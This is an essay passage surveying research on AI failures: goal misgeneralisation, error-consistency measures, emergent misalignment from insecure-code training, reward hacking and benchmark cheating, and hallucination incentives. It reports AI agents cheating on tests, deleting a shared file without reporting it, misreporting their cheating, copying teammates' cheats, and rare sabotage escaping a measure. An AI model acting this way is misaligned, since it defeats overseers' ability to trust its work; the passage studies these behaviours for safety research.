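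### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example of a capable system pursuing the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

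The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained for. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the player dies or gets stuck.

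Their formal definition depends on how the network behaves, not on what goals, if any, it has. Let τ be a record of the network's moves in the new setting. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of those moves for a player that pursues some reward, averaged over many possible rewards, and let p_dev(τ) be their probability for a program that pursues none. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the network earns little of the intended reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). These probabilities are usually too hard to calculate, but the researchers calculated them for a small grid world.

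A success rate alone can hide the problem. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained network got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels. But a program that only moved right, with random jumps and drops, got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path.

The remedy was a small change to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the network became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. But developers can only make such a change if they notice what the training levels have in common. They may also have left the goal undefined without realising it. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open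 whether the goal was the colour or the shape. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

The network's skill at getting through levels was not tied to particular levels. But a proponent of the parrot view could fairly call "go right" a surface pattern, since it was a coincidence in the training data. A system can therefore learn general skills while learning only a surface pattern about its goal.

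### Separating bias from variance

A language model has far more ways to go wrong than a game-playing network, so it is harder to tell whether its errors have a direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this with a standard idea from statistics. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a bias. One that gives a different reading each time has variance. The total error is made up of both:

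error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is 0 if a model makes exactly the same error every time, and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency. Statisticians usually estimate the consistent and inconsistent parts of the error by training many versions of a model. Hägele and colleagues instead asked one trained model the same question many times.

We can write each answer to a four-option question as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The squared error between the model's answer and the correct one is 0 if they match and 2 if they don't, because a wrong answer differs from the correct one by 1 in two positions. If the model is right 60% of the time, its average squared error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

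Suppose the model chooses B whenever it is wrong. Its average answer is then (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), while the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). This gives

bias² = 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32

variance = 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48

error-incoherence = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.60.

If the wrong answers are spread evenly over B, C and D, the average answer is about (0.6, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133). The squared bias falls to about 0.213, the variance rises to about 0.587, and error-incoherence is about 0.73.

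The split is useful because averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. With ten answers, the variance in the first case would fall from 0.48 to 0.048, but the squared bias would stay at 0.32. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers. They note that averaging is often impractical for a model that acts in the world. For example, averaging an agent's actions with those of other runs can't restore a file it has deleted.

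### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025. They used two multiple-choice tests, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the harder science test GPQA. They also used SWE-bench, in which models repair real software, and questions such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten different sets and collecting three answers with each. For the software tasks, they recorded which tests each repair passed.

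Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with length across all the models and tasks. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might have been the cause. To check this, they also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably less consistent. In a summary on Anthropic's research blog, they call the link with length their most robust finding. Setting a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the change associated with longer reasoning.

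Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

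A third piece of evidence is an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how consistently they seemed to pursue one set of goals. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent. With so few raters, the result mainly reflects their intuitions.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for bias that arises because the training objective differs from what the developers intended. Greater ability should reduce variance, as well as the bias that arises when a model falls short of its objective, but it won't correct a badly chosen objective. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training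 or testing without doing the intended task.

### What the measure misses

The study drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that "incoherence" ordinarily means muddled thinking or self-defeating behaviour, while the paper measured only a share of error. A model that almost never makes mistakes could score close to 1 and still be very good at pursuing goals. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and the team then revised its blog post.

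The worked example above exposes a related weakness. If a model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, its error is 2(1 − p) and its squared bias is 2(1 − p)². Its error-incoherence is therefore simply p. As accuracy rises, the measure becomes worse at distinguishing one repeated mistake from random ones:

| Share of answers that are correct | Error-incoherence if every mistake is the same | Error-incoherence if mistakes are spread over three options |
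|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Suppose a model sabotages one run in 20, at random times but always in the same way. It would score 0.95, which would make its failures look like almost pure noise. RobertM complained that the paper ignores models that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that such a model would show up as bias because it would consistently cause a particular unwanted outcome. That is true if the model sabotages every run, or does so every time a certain question comes up, but not if it does so rarely and unpredictably. This problem doesn't account for the finding about longer reasoning, because the long and short attempts were about equally accurate.

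*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* offers a different explanation of that finding. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a model could find a long argument for any of them. The inconsistency would then come from the questions rather than from how the models reason. The experiments can't rule this out. Whatever the cause, people who use a model on long tasks may find that two runs go wrong in different ways.

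RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about what the results imply for much more capable systems. RobertM pointed out that small networks in the step-by-step task had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a wrong aim, so their improvement is little evidence about future systems that might have one. Sohl-Dickstein answered that trends measured in small systems have often held for much larger ones, and that he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. But a trend can only be extended for what was measured, and most of these tasks had agreed correct answers and objectives that the researchers believe were not badly specified. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that developers reward for the wrong thing, which is the case Hägele and colleagues worry about.

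Inconsistent errors may also have several causes. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of an earlier instruction, one that doesn't check for a danger it could easily have discovered, and one that has all the relevant information and still makes a harmful choice. It proposes repeating an agent's failed tasks with the instruction restated just before the decision, then with an explicit chance to ask for more information. Any failures that remained would point to a problem with the agent's values. The essay predicts few such failures but reports no results.

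### Training on insecure code

The bias–variance study looked at how models fail on tasks they were meant to do. Other researchers deliberately train a model to do one thing badly, then check whether its other behaviour changes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiment that started this line of research. Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved acceptably and trained them further on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as intended, but they also became toxic and behaved badly in response to general prompts. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

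Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code that was presented as educational didn't produce it either. The second control is more revealing because the code was still insecure, but the apparent reason for writing it had changed from slipping a security hole into a user's program to helping students learn about one. The models' later behaviour depended on that apparent reason.

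Researchers have since proposed several explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to narrow training eroding a model's earlier safety training. The controls limit this explanation, because training on secure code or educational examples didn't have the same result. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to features inside the model that correspond to characters or personas, the same sort of internal signal as the Texas feature found in Claude. On that account, training on insecure code strengthens a bad character, which then also appears in conversations about other things. A third paper argues in its title that "emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard". If so, it is easier to train a model to behave badly in general than to behave badly only when writing code.

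These explanations are compatible. A model may have learned a bad character from ordinary text, safety training may have suppressed it, and a few thousand lines of insecure code may be enough to bring it back.

### From cheating to other misconduct

Developers don't deliberately train the models they sell to write insecure code, but reward hacking is more worrying because it can arise in ordinary training. If a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, a program that fools the tests earns the same reward as one that works. In late 2025, Anthropic researchers reported emergent misalignment from this kind of cheating in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (reinforcement learning). *School of reward hacks* found that models trained to cheat on harmless tasks went on to other misconduct. An August 2026 Anthropic study found that models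 which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to a Ukrainian-language news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

One remedy is "inoculation prompting", in which developers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, then leave out that request when they use the model. Researchers have found that this can make the model behave better afterwards. The educational control suggests why it might work. A model that cheats when told to is following instructions, so the training examples no longer link cheating with disobedience or bad faith.

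The improvement may be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind "contextual triggers". A model might pass ordinary safety tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training examples. Inoculation prompting is open to the same doubt, because a model that has learned to cheat only when it sees a particular instruction will seem to have stopped cheating if it is tested without that instruction.

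### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the results of its own safety tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

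| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Capable models therefore need not cheat often. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as ability increased. AISI thinks the details of training have a large influence on cheating.

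Cheating could become more dangerous even if its rate stayed constant, because a more capable model might find methods that do more damage or are harder to detect. AISI found that models did not reliably report their own cheating. When asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI treats its figures as minimums, since its software for detecting cheating can miss cases.

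Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating overall but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security puzzles under three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and the remaining cheats shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the testing system.

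These failures are partly random and partly consistent. It may be hard to predict whether Grok 4.7 will cheat on a given run, but when it does, it cheats to complete the task or satisfy a check. On the bias–variance measure, a model that cheated in the same way on half its runs would score 0.5 for incoherence, and one that did so on 0.8% of its runs would score 0.992. The second model would look almost entirely incoherent, even though it cheated less often and all its failures had the same purpose. A developer therefore needs to know how often a model fails and what its failures have in common, as well as how much they vary.

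### Cheating by example

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the Gray Swan results under a quotation that draws that inference. The training studies give it some support. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that cheating can also carry over from one task to another without further training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

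When told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

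Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A company that catches a cheat therefore also has to keep other agents from seeing it.

These results don't show that the agents shared a hidden goal. A program trained to continue text would be expected to copy what appears in its prompt, so the 94% fits the parrot view well. The new problem is harder to explain on that view if the agents had to work out a different way to cheat, but even then they could have picked up the general idea that cheating was normal in this setting. Cawley's quotation is also about higher stakes, and neither Vaid's experiments nor Gray Swan's rates directly test whether a model that cheats on a small task would cheat on a dangerous one.

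### Can imitation explain the spread?

Further training on insecure code can make a model toxic in conversation. This effect, an example of emergent misalignment, is hard to explain on the popular parrot view, which holds that a model only recombines patterns from its training text. On that view, the training should produce more insecure code and might also affect closely related answers, such as advice about passwords, but toxic conversation has little surface resemblance to insecure code.

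A defender of the parrot view can reasonably answer that the original training text is full of hackers, swindlers and fictional villains, who are often dishonest in one part of life and cruel in another. An assistant that secretly puts security holes in a customer's program resembles such a character, so a model trained on many examples of this continues the character in other settings. This also explains why the educational examples did no harm, because teachers who demonstrate security holes are not usually villains. The research on persona features gives the explanation some independent support.

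But the answer changes what "parrot" means. To continue the character, a model has to infer what kind of person would supply the flawed code, and then how that person would answer a question about something else. This is a kind of successful generalisation, even if the result is unwelcome, and it goes well beyond matching words. The answer is also not very reassuring, since a model that imitates a saboteur, like Alexander's machine that imitates Caesar, could still do damage.

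The proto-AGI view needs similar caution. A model that plays a bad character in some conversations may not have a lasting aim that it pursues across tasks. Inoculation prompting and the educational control both suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on context. CoinRun's network went right in level after level, but a language model's misconduct may not be as consistent.

For developers who want to patch a model, the breadth of the effect matters more than its cause. Developers who fix a fault with extra training examples usually check that the fault has gone. These experiments mean they also have to check behaviour that seems unrelated, because the examples may have taught the model something about what kind of assistant it is. For instance, examples that reward a model for passing a flawed test might raise its coding score while making it less honest elsewhere. Developers also have to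 check in more than one setting, since *Conditional misalignment* suggests that the problem may appear only when a particular trigger is present.

Researchers could test the character explanation more directly by inventing a harmless rule, such as never using a certain word on odd-numbered lines. They could train one model to break the rule while claiming to follow it, and another to break it openly. The character explanation predicts that only the first model will become more dishonest in other conversations, because stories contain many liars but nobody known for breaking that rule. If both models changed in the same way, the character explanation would explain the result poorly.

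## What follows if errors come from pattern-matching?

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer that the maximum daily dose of a medicine is eight tablets, when the limit on the leaflet is four. Researchers usually call a fluent, false statement like this a hallucination, though some reject the word because it suggests a mind. The parrot view explains the error easily, since sentences like this usually contain a number and the model supplied a likely one. But the explanation doesn't settle what the pharmacy should do. Emily Bender's arguments suggest that it shouldn't have used a text generator for medical advice. Gary Marcus's suggest using a different kind of system, one that stores facts about medicines and reasons from them. A software engineer would probably treat the error as a bug instead, and patch it by connecting the chatbot to a database of doses and adding a test for this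 error.

### Fewer systems, and someone responsible for them

On Bender's account, the model that gave the wrong dose was working normally, producing a likely sequence of words just as it does when the answer is right. Fixing some of the false answers therefore doesn't change what kind of system it is. Responsibility is also a problem, because a pharmacist has to answer for a wrong dose, whereas synthetic text can enter a conversation, as Bender and colleagues put it in 2021, "without any person or entity being accountable for it".

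"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mostly recommends steps for developers to take before they train a model. They should estimate how much energy the model will use and how much money it will cost, and assemble data that suit the task instead of whatever is easy to collect from the web. They should record why they chose the data, which uses the model suits, and whom its errors or misuse could hurt. They should also consult the people the system will affect, including those who will never use it.

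Bender and colleagues also recommend a "pre-mortem", an exercise businesses use before launching a product. The team imagines that the project has failed, works backwards to possible causes, and considers changing the design or dropping the plan. The pharmacy's team might imagine that a customer has overdosed, realise that many customers would ask questions at night when no pharmacist is on duty, and decide that the chatbot should only display the leaflet. This is closer to safety design than to patching because it starts from failures that nobody has seen yet.

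Sometimes the advice is not to build the system. Bender and colleagues want the field to back off from ever larger models, though they consider whether this would deprive marginalised groups of some benefits. In *ChatGP-why*, a 2023 talk about chatbots, Bender asked when, "if ever", synthetic text is safe, appropriate and desirable, and listed regulation among the ways forward. In 2026 Bender added that the pursuit of general-purpose learning lends legitimacy to tasks that make no sense, such as detecting "criminality" from a photograph of a face. An algorithm may beat chance on a dataset that supposedly represents such a task, but that wouldn't make the task any more legitimate.

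Much of this advice would still be sound if Bender were wrong about what models learn. A pharmacy should be responsible for its chatbot's advice whether or not the chatbot has an internal model of medicines. The case against using the chatbot at all depends more on the evidence, such as whether careful tests show that it makes fewer mistakes than the pharmacy's staff, and whether anyone can predict which questions it will get wrong.

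### A different kind of system

Marcus blames the models' architecture for their errors. In his 2022 exchange with Scott Alexander, he cited BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with 442 authors, which showed that larger models did better on some measures but not on others.

He proposed making the language model one component of a larger system with a memory for explicit statements. The pharmacy's system might store

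maximum daily dose (this medicine, adult) = 4 tablets.

The language model would turn the customer's question into a query. Ordinary software would look up the limit, subtract the three tablets the customer had already taken, and return 1. The language model would then put that answer into a sentence. Marcus also wanted systems to build long-term models of a changing world and reason about them, so that if the regulator lowered the limit, every later answer would reflect the change. He cited MRKL, a design from the company AI21 that connects a language model to outside modules such as a calculator, as one step in this direction.

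In 2022 Marcus said he would regard it as a paradigm shift if the field started using language models as only one part of a larger architecture that included a memory. Developers have since moved some way towards this. Chatbots now use calculators, search engines and programs, and many of the mathematical proofs of 2026 came in a form that software could check. The proofs support his view that explicit checks are valuable, but they lend less support to his doubts about neural networks, because a network had to find each proof before software could check it.

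A store of facts also depends on the rest of the system. If a customer types a brand name and the language model matches it to the wrong medicine, the software will return the wrong limit even if the stored facts are correct. For other requests, such as whether a letter of complaint sounds too angry, it is unclear which facts a developer should store. Marcus acknowledged that even if a shift is needed, he could be wrong about which one.

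### Repairing one kind of error at a time

Engineers who maintain a product usually can't wait for a new architecture, so they sort the product's errors into kinds and look for a repair for each. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, that this sorting matters because one wrong answer can come from several different failures. The pharmacy's chatbot could go wrong in at least five ways.

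| What went wrong | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The answer rests on an unsupported claim | The model makes up a limit of eight tablets | Retrieve the leaflet |
| A step doesn't follow | It finds the limit of four, but tells a customer who has taken three to take two more | Use a calculator or check the step |
| The model reuses an earlier error | It saved the wrong limit in its notes last week | Correct the notes and any answers based on them |
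| The answer contradicts the working | The working gives four and the reply gives eight | Compare the two before sending |
| The model answers when it shouldn't | The leaflet is missing and it guesses | Say so, or pass the question to a pharmacist |

A database of doses would keep the model from making up a limit, but it wouldn't correct the faulty subtraction. Yu and colleagues also warn that a model can accept a correction to one step and still reach the wrong result, so engineers need to recheck the final answer. When a company changes its training data, rewards and tools together, it can't tell from a better score which change helped.

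Engineers can also train a model on corrected examples, though the experiments with insecure code suggest that they should then check its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Training a model to reason better might also make it less accurate about facts. Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources and found no controlled comparison in which a single change improved reasoning and reduced factual accuracy. They regard the question as open, since the lack of such a comparison doesn't rule out a trade-off.

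### Why models make up facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proposes an explanation of how hallucination starts and why it persists. *Nature* published a fuller version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

A model trained to predict text can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that has read a million of them still can't work out one it has never seen, although it has learned where in a sentence the date belongs.

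To turn this into mathematics, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with judging whether a statement is true. Imagine a judge who sees a mixture, half true statements and half false ones chosen at random from E possible falsehoods. The judge accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the mixture, so if the judge accepts one, the model must write it more than twice as often as it appears there. The judge may also reject true statements. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur, it must then write other low-probability statements about as often, and nearly all of those are false. Apart from some small corrections,

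rate of false statements ≥ 2 × the judge's error rate.

If a model can't be used to tell true birthdays from false ones, it will often write false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler estimate from an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because these appear often. But lack of repetition can't explain every hallucination, since models often make up references to books and articles, which people tend to mention in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably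 than a database.

This weakens hallucination as evidence for the parrot view. Nobody could deduce an unpublished birthday by reasoning, so a made-up date is little evidence of whether a model can reason. The model's mistake was to answer instead of saying "I don't know". The mathematical result doesn't rule out that response, because it covers only calibrated models, and a chatbot that declines whenever it is unsure is no longer calibrated in that sense. Kalai and colleagues therefore deny that hallucination is an inherent defect of language models.

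### What the tests reward

Post-training could teach a model to decline, but developers choose between models and training methods largely by their scores on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model is 30% confident in an answer. If it guesses, it earns 0.3 points on average, and if it says "I don't know", it earns none. Now suppose that each wrong answer costs three points. The guess then earns

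0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8,

so it is better to decline. With a penalty of L, a guess is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% when L is 3.

The usual grading, which counts only correct answers, can score a model that guesses above one that declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines, but its accuracy score is slightly lower. Partial credit doesn't necessarily remove the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), WildBench grades replies on a ten-point scale, but its guidelines suggest a lower mark for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

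Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks award points instead of adding new tests for hallucination, which developers can ignore. They would also state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large.

If they are right, some hallucinations are a mild form of reward hacking, since guessing earns points without giving the user reliable information. Neither a bigger database nor Marcus's explicit memory would remove that incentive, because a model could still guess whenever the answer was missing.

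### Do the repairs work?

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple fix on four leading models from 2025. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it declines to answer. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with | No answer, without and with |
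|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

In every 100 questions, the check prevented about 30 wrong answers from GPT-5 but also removed about seven right ones. Most people would accept that trade for medical questions. But the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who ranked systems by accuracy would reject it. Two models can also differ in accuracy even if they give wrong answers about equally often. Without the check, Claude gave wrong answers about as often as Gemini, and much of the gap in their accuracy came from questions that Claude declined.

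Telling the models about a penalty helped even without the check. With one point off for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still overconfident. When the stated penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

The experiment shows that a useful repair would look worthwhile under different grading. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new grading, so the idea that hallucinations would fall if leaderboards adopted it is still a prediction. They also point out that users rarely say how serious an error would be for them. A pharmacy's customer won't specify a 99% confidence threshold, so the developer has to set one or train the model to recognise when a mistake would be serious.

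Telling a model to decline when it lacks evidence can also help, but it can cause unnecessary refusals. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, some of which the supplied evidence could not answer. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no unsupported answers, but they also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave some unsupported answers, particularly when pieces of evidence conflicted. A further test used 100 questions that should all have been declined, so a program that refused everything would have got full marks. Developers need to measure both unsupported answers and unnecessary refusals.

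Retrieval addresses the cause of made-up facts more directly, because a model given the leaflet doesn't have to recall the dose. Kalai and colleagues count retrieval and tools among the effective remedies, but note that hallucinations persist in the best models. Some questions have no published answer, so a model with a search engine still has to recognise when to stop. Written-out reasoning also helps. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes GPT-5 as having "significantly fewer hallucinations especially when reasoning", though they still occur.

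Fewer factual errors don't necessarily make a system dependable. In the lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reported that models released by three leading companies over about two years improved steeply in accuracy on two benchmarks, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. His team measured reliability by whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes, can tell whether it succeeded, and avoids irreversible damage.

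Narayanan points out that two different agents can both have an accuracy of 70%. One always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 30% chance of failing on any task. A pharmacy could use the first agent for the medicines it handles correctly and fix its errors on the others one by one. The second could fail on any medicine, so there would be no group it could safely handle and no specific fault to fix.

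### When a repair hides the error

A repair can make errors harder to notice without making them rarer. Suppose the pharmacy responds to the complaint by blocking any reply that contains the words "eight tablets". The chatbot can still give wrong dosage information in other words, such as by telling a customer to take two tablets every three hours, which adds up to 16 a day.

General improvements can have a similar effect. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models in OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. Early models often avoided questions. Later ones, which were larger and had more post-training, were much more likely to give a plausible but wrong answer, and human checkers often missed the errors on difficult questions. The later models also answered more questions correctly,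 but the researchers found no level of difficulty at which users could trust every answer.

Those results describe models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since shown that newer models can decline to answer. GPT-5-mini often does, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the SimpleQA questions. But the other three models in the *Nature* experiment of 2026 declined 7% of the time or less unless researchers added the check. The tendency to answer regardless therefore persisted in late 2025, although it varied widely between developers.

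The check that compares two answers can also hide errors. Like averaging, it does little about a mistake the model makes every time. After the check, GPT-5 still answered 14% of questions incorrectly. If a company advertised that its chatbot had confirmed each answer, customers might trust those remaining errors more than before.

Errors may also become harder for engineers to detect. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to keep its reasoning short can remove cues that monitors rely on, with little loss of accuracy, so benchmark scores would hardly reflect the change.

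To find out whether a repair removed an error or only hid it, the pharmacy could ask about the same medicine in new words, ask about other medicines, and have a pharmacist check a random sample of the replies that passed every filter. If only the original question now gets the right answer, the repair is too narrow.

### AI as normal technology

Repairs won't remove every error, so governments and companies also need ways to limit the harm. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor propose ways to do this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly, and argue that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool.

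The argument doesn't depend on the parrot view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect the economy gradually however fast AI methods improve, because companies have to build products, and workers, firms and laws have to adapt. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they stress that they predict slow change "not because capabilities will hit a wall". They found it strange that readers disappointed by GPT-5 became more sympathetic to their essay, since a single model's abilities shouldn't count for or against the essay.

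They do take errors seriously. One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on doctors who had recognised the illness. Someone who holds the parrot view would expect a shortcut like this, but the remedy is ordinary product safety, which means testing the tool where people will use it before they depend on it.

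For risks that nobody can predict, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing now to limit harm later. Their measures include reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, early-warning systems, and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems. They call these "no regret" policies because they should help whichever forecast about AI is right.

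Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whoever or whatever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, which they think would concentrate power and leave everyone else unprepared if a model leaked. They concede that some of the alternatives, such as encouraging companies to release open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

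The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of the risks. He argues that models develop dangerous abilities that even their developers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because freely available models follow close behind the leading ones. They grant that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for companies to adopt AI. They also write that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

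Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience programme depends on legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the American government's record on these as underwhelming. A hospital with weak defences gains nothing from an unfunded resilience policy. A restriction might give governments a few extra months, which could be valuable if they used the time to strengthen such defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can help defenders prepare.

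### Does the view breed complacency?

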